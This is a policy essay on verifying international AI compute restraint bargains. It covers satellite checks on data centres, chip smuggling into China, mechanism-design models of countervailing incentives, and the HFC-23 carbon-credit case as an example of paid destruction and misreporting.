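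Images work well against false claims about buildings that should already exist. In November 2025, images of Stargate UAE showed two partly built data centres and no clear sign of others, which would have contradicted a claim that ten were under construction. The database has no later images of the site, so for most of 2026 the public check on the campus depended partly on what its builders chose to announce. The estimates for late 2026 rest on disclosures, chip availability and the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which ran more than a year late.

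The method is much weaker at detecting concealment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers find sites through company announcements, news, social media, other databases and satellite imagery. These sources are more likely to cover projects whose owners want attention. A site that nobody has mentioned is less likely to enter the database, so a site's absence is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

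The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several checks for future AI agreements, because company publications are not reliable enough on their own. The study draws on Epoch AI's project, so its agreement with Epoch AI's figures does not independently confirm them.

### Restricted chips in China

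The evidence about hidden compute mainly concerns China. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, and buyers who obtain them anyway have a reason to hide them from American enforcement. But no agreement requires China to declare its compute, so this is not yet the kind of concealment that would matter to a restraint bargain.

The most reliable figures come from prosecutions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of which never left the United States. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

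Estimates of the whole trade are far larger and less certain. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the ordinary price, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips that buyers wanted most. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. The guilty pleas have since disproved that, but they do not show whether the true figure is nearer the bottom or the top of the CNAS range.

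Even the low estimate is large enough to matter under the draft treaty, which limits an undeclared cluster to sixteen H100s. But the chips went to many buyers, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. A company that bought chips in breach of American law would be reluctant to list them in a register that American inspectors would read. China could then submit an incomplete declaration without intending to deceive anyone. An amnesty for past purchases might do more than the threat of a search to make the declaration complete.

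The most public dispute is about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could at first sell there legally. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation in total. The two figures could both be right, because DeepSeek's covers only the chips used in one training run, but many commentators treated them as contradictory.

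More serious allegations followed in June 2025, when a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, which it could not legally have bought. Nvidia disputed this, saying DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that the company had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which are newer and were also banned from sale to China. Both officials spoke anonymously and neither published evidence. They may well have had good intelligence, but outsiders can't check it, and a payer relying on similar material would have trouble convincing its partners.

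### Claiming strength without naming the supplier

DeepSeek's figures show how reporting weaker hardware can make a programme look stronger. If 2,048 second-rate chips are enough to build a model near the frontier, the company's engineers must be very good and American export controls must be having little effect. Any undisclosed H100s would weaken both conclusions. A state in the same position could understate its chips and overstate its skill without contradicting itself, and inspectors could easily count the chips but not measure the skill.

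Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is a stronger example. Its Ascend processors are central to the argument that China can do without American technology. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a main component made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, although American rules forbid TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, later estimated that there were more than two million of these components. Huawei answered that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the rules took effect in 2020. If the center's account is right, part of what looked like Chinese manufacturing capacity was a finite stockpile of components from Taiwan.

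But Huawei does not always exaggerate. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the United States had overstated the company's achievements and that its best chip was still a generation behind American ones. Perhaps Ren was being modest, or perhaps Huawei did not want to alarm Washington into tightening export controls. Some of the boldest claims for Chinese AI have come from Nvidia, which would earn more if Washington let it sell in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race. American officials also have reasons to slant their estimates, since low figures for Huawei's output suggest that the controls work and high figures for smuggling support requests for more enforcement.

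The Chinese government surely feels both pressures. It benefits if Washington thinks that export controls are futile, and it doesn't want to help American investigators trace chips. The low demand for Nvidia's H200 that Bessent described is consistent with this, but outsiders would see the same low demand if some buyers were getting better chips elsewhere. These motives don't prove that the government misstated anything. The claims about DeepSeek and Huawei concern companies, and there is no public evidence that Beijing directed them to mislead anyone.

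The UAE has arrived at a similar combination of publicity and secrecy for quite different reasons. It has advertised one of the largest AI projects in the world, but the exact location of Stargate UAE was not publicly known until an Iranian video purported to show it in April 2026. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the country, which is enough to explain why officials are now considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. A foreign inspector would still face a huge announced plan and dispersed, partly buried sites, as they might in a state that wanted to exaggerate its programme and conceal it.

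### The nearest thing to a paid promise

The UAE has also made the deal that comes closest to a restraint bargain. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. It gave up a partner, though, rather than limiting its own programme, which is growing as a result of the deal. Overstating its computing capacity would not have got it more in return for cutting those ties. Exaggerating the ties themselves might have, but nothing in the Reuters account suggests that it did so.

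No state appears to have exaggerated its AI programme in order to be paid for limiting it. This is weak evidence about how states would behave under a restraint bargain, because nobody is offering such payments. Governments that exaggerate today are mostly trying to attract investors, impress voters or discourage rivals, and a payment for restraint would add a new motive.

The existing cases are more informative about how hard a bluff would be to recognise. As of late 2026, the UAE has announced 5 GW, has built 200 MW and is revising the rest. There are good commercial and military explanations for all of this, but a state that had invented the last 4 GW to raise its price could present the same record. To tell the two apart, a payer would need evidence of what the planners expected, such as internal forecasts. Satellites cannot supply that evidence, and a state has little reason to hand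 it over before the price is agreed.

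## Do the two incentives cancel each other?

A payer that cannot find out what a state's planners expect may still be able to offer terms under which the state gains nothing by lying. Economists have worked on this problem for decades. In one of their standard examples, a regulated company exaggerates its costs to get a higher price. Some companies could also gain by understating their costs. When both incentives concern the same private fact, they can offset each other, sometimes completely. But the conditions are strict, and a restraint bargain would have trouble meeting them.

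### A company with two ways to lie

Lewis and Sappington (1989) coined the term in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, which studies a regulated company with a fixed cost of operating at all and a running cost for each unit it makes. Companies with low running costs have high fixed costs, perhaps because they bought better machinery. The regulator knows this pattern but not the costs of the particular company it is dealing with.

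Suppose there are only two kinds of company, with the invented costs below. The regulator asks the company which kind it is, orders more units if that kind makes them cheaply, and pays exactly what a company of that kind would spend.

| | Cheap to run | Expensive to run |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per unit | $10 | $20 |
| Fixed cost | $600 | $100 |
| Units ordered | 60 | 40 |
| Payment | $1,200 | $900 |
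| Result of posing as the other kind | Loses $100 | Loses $100 |

If the company whose units cost $10 each claims that they cost $20, the regulator pays it $900 for 40 units. It spends $400 making them and still has its fixed cost of $600, so it loses $100. If the company whose units cost $20 each claims that they cost $10, it gets $1,200 for 60 units and spends $1,300, so it also loses $100. Both companies do best by telling the truth, and the regulator doesn't have to pay them extra to do so.

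This works because the gap between the fixed costs, $500 here, is neither too small nor too large. Laffont and Martimort (2001) derive the limits for two types in their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*. The gap has to be more than the difference in running costs times the smaller order ($10 × 40 = $400) and less than that difference times the larger order ($10 × 60 = $600). With a gap of $300, the company with cheap units would gain by overstating its running cost, and with a gap of $700, the company with expensive units would gain by understating its own to collect the larger fixed payment. The two incentives therefore don't have to match exactly to cancel.

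### The general condition

Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, bring the various models together in one framework. The agent, meaning the party with the private information, has the payoff

U = u(l, θ) + t

Here *l* is an action that both sides can observe, such as the number of units the company makes. θ (theta) is the private fact, such as the company's running cost, and *t* is the payment it receives. The function *u* gives the action's value to the agent before payment, which is negative if the action only costs the agent money. In a restraint bargain, *l* could be the number of chips that a state disables and θ the number it owns. The framework is general enough to cover this case, since *Modelling countervailing incentives in adverse selection models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2017) mentions an international agency dealing with national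 governments as a possible payer.

l∗(θ) is the action the payer would choose if it could see θ, and u_θ is the change in *u* when θ rises slightly and the action stays the same. The sign of u_θ determines which way the agent wants to lie. If u_θ is negative, an agent with a higher θ needs more money to carry out the same action, so agents gain by overstating θ. If u_θ is positive, a higher θ makes the action less of a burden, so agents gain by understating θ.

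Aguirre and Beitia prove that the incentives are countervailing if and only if some type θ̂, strictly between the lowest and highest possible values of θ, satisfies

u_θ(l∗(θ̂), θ̂) = 0

For some agent in the middle, with type θ̂, a slightly different θ would not change the burden of the action the payer wants from it. Agents on one side of θ̂ want to overstate θ, and agents on the other side want to understate it. The proof assumes that u_θ either never falls or never rises as θ increases. The result is useful because a payer can apply the test without first working out the best contract, although Aguirre and Beitia call the result almost tautological.

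To apply the condition to the company example, suppose the running cost per unit, θ, can be anything from $10 to $20, and fixed costs fall by $50 for every dollar that θ rises. When θ rises by a dollar, a company that makes *l* units spends *l* dollars more on running costs and $50 less on fixed costs, so u_θ = 50 − *l*. If the regulator would ideally order 80 − 2θ units, which gives 60 and 40 at the two ends as before, then u_θ = 2θ − 30. This is negative below $15, zero at $15 and positive above it. Companies with running costs below $15 want to overstate them, and companies with running costs above $15 want to understate them.

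The incentives cancel less completely here than with two types, because companies can now tell small lies. The $10 company still loses $100 by claiming a running cost of $20, but it gains $12.50 by claiming a cost of $12.50. To keep every company honest while ordering these quantities, the regulator would have to leave the companies at each end of the range a profit of $25. The opposed incentives still help the regulator a great deal, because if all companies had the same known fixed cost, they could gain only by overstating, and the $10 company would need a profit of $500.

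### Why the middle gets one contract

The regulator can eliminate even the $25 profits by paying every company $1,100 for 50 units. At exactly that quantity, the lower fixed cost offsets any extra running cost, so every company spends $1,100 in total. No company makes a profit, and none has a reason to lie.

Such a uniform order is wasteful for companies at the ends of the cost range, which should make 60 or 40 units, but nearly right for those close to the middle. The regulator therefore does best by giving companies in the middle range one contract and those at the ends different ones. If all running costs between $10 and $20 are equally likely, and the regulator cares about its own net benefit and not the company's profit, the shared contract covers the half of companies with costs between $12.50 and $17.50.

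Laffont and Martimort explain the same result by noting that companies on both sides of the middle are drawn to imitate those in the middle. To discourage them, the regulator orders less from companies just below the middle and more from those just above it. It has to stop when the two orders are equal, because beyond that point companies with expensive units would produce more than companies with cheap units, and no set of payments could keep both honest.

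Not all countervailing incentives lead to a shared contract. In *On Countervailing Incentives*, Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare (1995) found that the outcome depends on the curvature of the agent's utility as the private fact changes. In one case Aguirre and Beitia describe, the curvature is strong enough to reverse the lies, so that low types understate and high types overstate. A payer therefore cannot assume that states with small AI programmes will overstate them and states with large ones will hide them.

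Under a shared contract in a restraint bargain, a range of states would make the same cut for the same money. A state within the range would gain nothing by arguing about the exact size of its programme. This might also suit diplomats, who often have to treat countries alike. The drawback is that a state with a fairly serious programme would give up no more than a state with a modest one.

### A price for each chip

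A simpler model, with invented figures, illustrates how the incentives might oppose each other when the payer buys chips. A state owns 100,000 chips. Using each one over the life of the agreement is worth *v* = $20,000 to the state, and another chip would cost *c* = $30,000, close to the 2025 price of an H100. Because *c* is higher than *v*, the state has no reason to buy more chips for its own use. The agreement requires members to declare all their chips, and the payer gives *p* dollars for each chip that inspectors count and disable. For now, nobody searches for undeclared chips.

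The state compares *p* with *v* for every chip it owns, and *p* with *c* for every chip it could buy. If the payer offers $12,000, the state hides its chips, because each is worth $8,000 more in use than the payer offers. If the payer offers $25,000, the state gains $5,000 on each chip it already owns and hands over, but would lose $5,000 on each chip it bought to hand over, so it declares exactly the 100,000 it has.

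At $35,000 a chip, the state hands over all its chips, then buys more to hand over at a profit of $5,000 each. Buying 50,000 would earn it $250 million and cost the payer $1.75 billion. Inspectors would find nothing wrong with the declaration, since every chip listed exists and none has been left out. The payer would be paying to remove capacity that nobody would have built otherwise, as has happened in a climate scheme.

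A payer may sometimes have to accept a few needless chips if a lower rate would make states hide more. *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) reports a similar result for companies that waste real money to increase the costs that auditors verify. It found that the best scheme still tolerates some padding, because this reduces the profits that the regulator has to leave to low-cost companies.

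If inspectors also search for hidden chips, with a 20 per cent chance of finding each one and a fine of $50,000, the expected fine is $10,000 per hidden chip. Hiding a chip is then worth only $10,000 to the state, and it will hand the chip over for any payment above that.

| Payment per chip | Without a search | With an expected fine of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | Hides chips | Hides chips |
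| $10,000 to $20,000 | Hides chips | Declares truthfully |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | Declares truthfully | Declares truthfully |
| Above $30,000 | Buys chips to surrender | Buys chips to surrender |

If *f* is the expected fine, the state is honest when *p* is between *v* − *f* and *c*. Inspection lowers the bottom of this range, doubling its width from $10,000 to $20,000. The payer can now set a rate well below the cost of a new chip, which gives states less reason to build for payment.

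That margin matters because chips can get cheaper. If the payment were $25,000 per chip, a price fall of just over a sixth would make it profitable to buy chips for surrender. At $15,000, the price would have to halve. Older models could make this profitable sooner. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported on a new marketplace for used chips in July. If a state could buy an old chip for $18,000 and the payer counted it the same as a new one, the state would profit from a payment of $25,000 but not $15,000. The payer could also avoid this by paying for computing capacity instead of the number of chips.

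The search costs money too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier AI. Cooperation can last only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Compute keeps growing, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side would have less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can be supported only through month 18.9. An expected fine that is high enough when the parties sign may therefore be too low two years later.

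### The missing $500 million

At $15,000 per chip, an honest state receives $1.5 billion for chips that are worth $2 billion to it. Once it has joined, it still does best by being honest, since hiding every chip would leave it with only $1 billion after expected fines. But a state that stays out faces no fines and keeps the full $2 billion, so it will join only if the payer adds a lump sum of at least $500 million.

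Even at the lower rate, the payer therefore still spends $2 billion in total, as it would at $20,000 per chip without a lump sum. The lower rate does give the state less incentive to acquire more chips, but only if the lump sum does not grow with the number of chips. If the payer instead adds $5,000 per chip, the rate is back at $20,000.

The payer can't offer every state the same lump sum either. A payment of $500 million would give a state with 60,000 chips $200 million too much, while a state with 140,000 chips would lose $200 million by joining and would refuse. The payer therefore has to set a sum for each state before inspectors arrive, which again gives states a reason to exaggerate.

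Good sales records would solve part of this. The payer could base the lump sum on the chips the state owned on some past date, so that later purchases would not increase it. If the payer also knew *v*, it could drop the lump sum and pay $20,000 per chip. The payment would then equal the state's loss however many chips it had, so even a small expected fine would be enough to make the state declare them all. Aguirre and Beitia's framework includes this as the special case where u_θ is zero for every type and private information costs the payer nothing.

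But *v* is also private, and inspectors cannot count it. Suppose the state claims that each chip is worth $25,000 to it. Its apparent loss at a rate of $15,000 is now $1 billion, so it can ask for a lump sum twice as large as before. The payer could then overpay by $500 million even if it knows the exact number of chips.

Market prices give the payer only a rough idea of *v*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Over a year of continuous use, those rates come to about $24,000 and $31,000 per chip, before electricity and other costs. Rents also change quickly. According to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, the hourly rate rose by 22 per cent in the month to early September, whereas The Information's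 *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. A state could use real figures to support quite different values of *v* by choosing the month and the measure.

Both *v* and *c* also differ between countries. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in China, to as much as $82,000. When chips are that scarce, owners value the ones they have more highly and have less reason to buy extra ones to surrender. If a payer set one worldwide rate, Chinese owners might hide chips while buyers elsewhere acquired them for the payment. Market prices also don't show what a chip is worth to a government that wants it for its army or to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

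Overstating *v* has one disadvantage for the state. If its chips were really worth $30,000 each in use, it would hide them at any rate below $20,000, even with the expected fine of $10,000. A payer that believed the claim would therefore have to search harder or raise the fine. This might discourage a state from exaggerating if it plans to hide chips, but a state that means to surrender them all would have less to fear from a tougher search and could keep exaggerating.

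### Could the payer avoid asking?

One option is to offer a short menu and let each state choose. In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013) study countries that may have private information about what it costs them to cut pollution. Under their simple menu, a country can either make a fixed contribution to a green fund, or make a different contribution and receive a subsidy for each unit of effort. Countries that can cut pollution cheaply take the subsidy, and the others make the fixed contribution. In simulations, this menu achieves most of what the best possible scheme could under the same limits on information.

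A restraint bargain could similarly offer several combinations of a rate per chip and a lump sum. Evans (2010), in *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility*, finds that whether such menus can match the best contract depends on the shape of the curve that relates the private fact to the value of refusing. A payer that is unsure what one state's chips are worth is unlikely to know this curve for all states. A menu may still help, but the payer has to guess at the lump sums.

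The payer could also fill the gap with something other than money. *The principal–agent model with multilateral externalities* (Helm and Wirl, 2014) presents a climate model in which the payer uses its own emissions as well as subsidies to persuade another country to join. The subsidy can become negative, so that the other country both cuts its emissions and pays. If a state valued American restraint at $500 million, it might accept $15,000 per chip without a lump sum. It would then have a reason to pretend that it cared little about American restraint.

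Threats can have the same effect. If the draft treaty's export controls on non-members would cost the state $500 million, it would no longer need a lump sum to join. How much a state fears exclusion is also partly private, but the payer doesn't need the exact figure if the threat is large enough. It is difficult to make such a threat believable, however. Martimort and Sand-Zantman find that countries could achieve the ideal outcome if they could punish non-members as harshly as possible, but consider such threats unrealistic. If members cannot punish non-members at all, no scheme that keeps countries truthful is better than having no agreement.

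A state's claims about *v* will matter most if it has a strong bargaining position. In *Funding global public goods*, Bayer and Urpelainen (2013) model recipients that demand payment for projects that benefit everyone. When donors fund a project jointly, the recipient can secure a large surplus, which gives even donors that care about the project a reason to oppose joint funding. A group of rich states paying for AI restraint could face the same problem.

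### Will the payer keep its word?

In the theory, the payer usually has a much stronger position. Laffont and Martimort assume that it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a court enforces the contract, but no court could force the United States or China to keep paying.

The state cannot get its disabled chips back, but the payer could stop paying for them. Suppose the payer promises $2 billion in five yearly instalments of $400 million and stops after two. The state has then given up $2 billion worth of chips for $800 million. If it expects the payer to stop early, it may demand all the money at the start or hide some chips as insurance. Regular payments fail for a similar reason in Stafford and Trager's model.

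An honest declaration can also hurt the state in later negotiations. If the state admits that its chips are worth $20,000 each, the payer knows how little it can offer at renewal. A state that expects to bargain again may therefore prefer to exaggerate from the beginning, even if the first agreement rewards honesty.

### What if the count is wrong?

The upper limit of the honest range, $30,000 in the example, is the cost of the cheapest item that inspectors will accept as a working chip. If a state can pass off broken chips that cost $5,000 each, it profits from surrendering them at any rate above $5,000, but it still hides its working chips at any rate below $10,000. No rate then makes it honest in both respects, and between $5,000 and $10,000 it would hide working chips and surrender broken ones at the same time.

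A reliable count is therefore worth a lot to the payer. In *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, Krähmer and Strausz (2024) study Lewis and Sappington's setting when the agent can lie in only one direction, because evidence would expose the opposite lie. They prove that the payer then always does strictly better, since it no longer has to pay the agent to be honest in both directions. A payer dealing with AI programmes would be in much the same position, because inflated counts are easier to expose than hidden chips.

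Several proposals would make the count more reliable. Like the draft treaty, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would track new chips from the factory onwards, and it adds that covert factories cannot produce frontier chips today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inventory audits and records of who has held each component. Scher and colleagues propose certified destruction, which a payer could also make a condition of payment.

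Tracking would also help discourage states from buying chips just to surrender them for payment. If the records show when each chip left the factory and where it went, the payer can refuse to buy any that arrived after a set date. It could then offer more than $30,000 without encouraging states to buy more chips. But the method works best for chips made after tracking begins, and many chips may be missing from the records, including those already smuggled into China.

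### Two private facts and a payment for plans

In Lewis and Sappington's model, the regulator knows how the company's fixed and running costs are related, so the company has only one private fact. If it claims a high running cost, it also admits to a low fixed cost. Without that known relationship, the $10 company could claim a running cost of $20 and a fixed cost of $600, with nothing to limit either claim.

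A state's existing chips and its future plans have no such fixed relationship, which is why the invented state could declare 80,000 chips and a plan for 500,000. Aguirre and Beitia leave a general theorem for several private facts to future research, but Laffont and Martimort explain that when two private facts can each vary continuously, the payer's best contract always leads some agents to refuse. If the payer cuts every payment slightly, it saves money on nearly everyone and loses only the few agents whose costs are high in both respects. A company regulator may find this acceptable. In a restraint bargain, however, the states that refuse would probably be those that value their programmes most, and the payer may fear them more than all the others.

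The chip model avoids the problem because it includes no payment for plans. Suppose the payer now adds $2,000 for each planned chip above the declared number, as in the earlier example. Hiding a chip earns the state another $2,000, so the honest range moves only slightly, from $10,000–$30,000 to $12,000–$32,000. At a rate of $15,000, the state still declares all 100,000 of its chips, but it can also claim a plan for 500,000, which earns it $800 million instead of the $100 million an honest plan would earn.

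The payer could link the two facts with a rule, for example by refusing to recognise any plan for more than twice the declared stock. A state that declared 100,000 chips could then collect at most $200 million for its plans, and every chip it hid would reduce that maximum by $2,000. Hiding chips and exaggerating plans would then work against each other. But the rule would still overpay the state by $100 million, and it would underpay a state that really meant to triple its stock, which might then refuse to join. Losing $2,000 would also do little to deter a state from hiding a chip worth $20,000 in use, so the payer would still need inspectors to search for hidden chips.

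## What happened when the same activity was first paid for and then limited?

From 2006, buyers in rich countries paid chemical factories, most of them in China, to destroy a waste gas called HFC-23. The payments had largely stopped by the end of 2014, and from 2015 China and India set out to cut emissions of the gas through policy and regulation. This is the closest thing to a trial of both incentives on the same activity. While factories were being paid, they reported their destruction accurately, but some made extra gas to destroy. Under the limits, reported emissions nearly disappeared, but measured emissions reached a record high.

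### A waste gas worth 11,700 credits a tonne

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Factories make HCFC-22 by replacing two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine, but in some molecules the reaction replaces all three and produces HFC-23 instead. Factories produce 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Careful operation lowers this rate but cannot bring it to zero. HFC-23 stays in the air for about 228 years, and under the climate rules of the time, a tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2).

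The money came through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of CO2, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Companies and governments in rich countries bought the credits and could then emit that much more. A factory that installed an incinerator for its HFC-23 could therefore sell 11,700 credits for every tonne it burned.

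According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could burn HFC-23 for less than €1 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. Öko-Institut (2014), a German research institute, put the cost below €0.10 at plants that already had the equipment. So at the peak, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned about €280,000 and cost less than €12,000. China taxed the revenue at 65 per cent, which still left the factory nearly €100,000. By July 2015, 19 projects had received credits for 540 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about a third of all the credits the CDM had issued.

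The payment was therefore well above the top of the honest range in the earlier chip example, the point at which a state starts producing things in order to surrender them. At a waste rate of 3 per cent, each tonne of refrigerant earned 351 credits, worth about €8,400 at the peak. A factory could make money on refrigerant it would otherwise have had no reason to produce.

### Making more in order to destroy it

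The CDM's regulators saw this danger and capped what each factory could claim. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, describe the rules that covered most of the projects. Only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2001 and 2004 could take part, which excluded new factories built for the credits. The cap was the factory's highest yearly output of refrigerant in that period multiplied by its lowest waste rate, or by 3 per cent if that was lower.

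The HFC-23 programme became public in 2003, with more than a year of the baseline period left. Suppose a factory that normally made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, at a waste rate of 3 per cent, raised its output to 15,000 tonnes in 2004. Its ceiling would rise from 300 tonnes of HFC-23 to 450, and the extra 150 tonnes would be worth about 1.8 million credits in every later year. One year of high output was enough to raise the ceiling. Inflating the waste rate was harder, because the rule took the lowest figure, so the factory would have had to run badly every year.

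Munnings and colleagues cite earlier research that found factories increased their waste gas during the baseline years. Chinese production of the refrigerant was already growing fast, so ordinary business could also explain a jump in 2004. It is a less likely explanation for what factories did after the credits began. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it, and that the crediting rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. According to the campaign group EIA (2010), yearly output at several plants matched the amount eligible for credits, having previously been lower or more variable. Two plants, one in China and one in Mexico, cut their monthly output to less than a quarter of its average once they had reached the eligible amount.

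The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the rules. There is also some evidence that the factories did not deliberately raise their waste rates over time. Across the 12 plants that Munnings and colleagues studied, the average waste rate fell from 3.2 per cent in 2002 to 2.83 per cent in 2012. But well-run American plants had achieved rates as low as 1.5 per cent, and a factory paid for its waste had little reason to cut it that far.

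Some Russian plants earned credits through a sister scheme with different rules. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that their waste gases increased sharply after crediting began in 2008.

The CDM's board suspended its crediting method in 2010, after a UN panel confirmed major loopholes, according to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2011). A later version of the method assumed a waste rate of only 1 per cent, so a factory with a rate of 3 per cent could claim credits for about a third of its gas. New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. By then most of the factories were near the end of their first seven years of credits.

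### How much of the reduction was real?

A credit for gas that would never have existed does harm, because its buyer emits a real tonne of CO2 in exchange. But the ceiling also had an opposite effect. It stayed fixed for years, so a factory that would have grown beyond it even without the CDM had to destroy some gas without earning credits. Munnings and colleagues, writing for the American research institute Resources for the Future, estimated both effects between 2006 and 2013 for 12 plants, which received credits for 41,527 tonnes of HFC-23.

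| Assumed emissions without the CDM | Credited, but no real reduction (tonnes) | Real reduction, but no credit (tonnes) | Net change in emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They think the net effect was most likely close to zero. In the intermediate case, about one credit in seven was for gas that would not have been emitted even without the credits, but the destruction of other gas that earned no credits offset this.

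This result depends heavily on what the factories would have done otherwise, which nobody observed. The low case assumes that they would have installed incinerators without being paid, but Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that did. The high case uses a forecast for developing countries as a whole, including new factories, so it probably overstates the growth of old ones. The intermediate case is more plausible, but it uses a growth rate suggested by one expert. Assuming also that two suspicious plants stayed open only for the credits changes the intermediate estimate from no effect to a net increase of 2,736 tonnes.

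If the intermediate case is right, buyers got about one tonne of reduction for each credit but overpaid, spending up to €24 on something that cost less than €1. Munnings and colleagues suggest paying directly for the incinerators instead, which would have removed the reward for making more gas.

### The reports were accurate all the same

Factories had to monitor how much gas they destroyed, and outside auditors checked the figures before the CDM issued any credits. The scientific panel of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, later made a separate check. Its *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) compared emissions calculated from air samples with those implied by countries' reports. From 1995 to 2014, the two differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 1,000 tonnes. That period includes 2010 and 2011,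 when CDM projects reported destroying nearly 10,000 tonnes a year, mostly in China.

So the factories were burning the gas they were paid to burn, but air samples could not show whether they had produced some of it just to be paid for burning it. If a factory produces an extra 100 tonnes and burns it all, none reaches the atmosphere and the auditors find the report accurate, but the buyer has paid for a reduction that did not happen. Better instruments at the chimney would not have helped, because the false part of the claim was about what the factory would have done without the money.

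### Reported emissions fell while measured emissions rose

When the payments stopped, emissions climbed again, from 9,600 tonnes in 2009 to 14,500 in 2014. China and India, the two largest producers of the refrigerant, then took action. China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45 per cent in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017, and India ordered its producers in October 2016 to incinerate the gas. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that these measures should have lowered global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes. Instead, they found emissions of about 14,900 tonnes in 2017 and 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest ever.

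Their figures come from five stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. The stations are far from any factory, so they record the background level of HFC-23 in the whole atmosphere. Up to 12 times a day, instruments there separate the gases in an air sample, identify HFC-23 by the mass of its molecules and compare its amount with that in a reference gas. A computer model divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes by latitude and height, simulates how the gas moves between them and finds the yearly emissions that best reproduce the measurements.

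The result is easy to check roughly by hand. In 2018 the atmosphere contained 31.1 parts per trillion of HFC-23, and the level was rising by 1.1 parts per trillion a year. One part per trillion of the whole atmosphere is about 12,400 tonnes of this gas, so the rise required emissions of about 13,600 tonnes. About 1,700 tonnes more replaced the gas that broke down during the year. The total of 15,300 tonnes is within the published figure's margin of error.

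Stanley and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Factories may not have destroyed the waste they said they had, which would make the reports incorrect. Or somebody may have been making unreported refrigerant and venting the waste, which would make the reports incomplete. Air measurements from a mountain or a beach thousands of kilometres away can't distinguish between the two.

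Failed destruction probably explains a large part of the gap. China and India reported preventing 17,100 tonnes of emissions in 2017, but the measurements imply that all developing countries together prevented only about 4,700. If China's cuts were real and India were responsible for the gap, India's emissions would have had to rise by 690 per cent in two years. If hidden production were responsible, a gap of 12,500 tonnes at a waste rate of 3 per cent would require more than 400,000 tonnes of unreported refrigerant, over 40 per cent of the world's reported output.

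### Ten years of looking for the missing gas

Stations closer to the factories have helped locate the emissions. Scientists estimate from measurements on the South Korean island of Jeju that eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, down from 8,000 in 2019. China reported 900 tonnes for the entire country. Montzka and colleagues calculate that this difference accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the global gap in 2023. According to a summary by IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, an earlier report from the same panel attributed between 18 and 55 per cent of the gap from 2015 to 2022 to unreported Chinese emissions.

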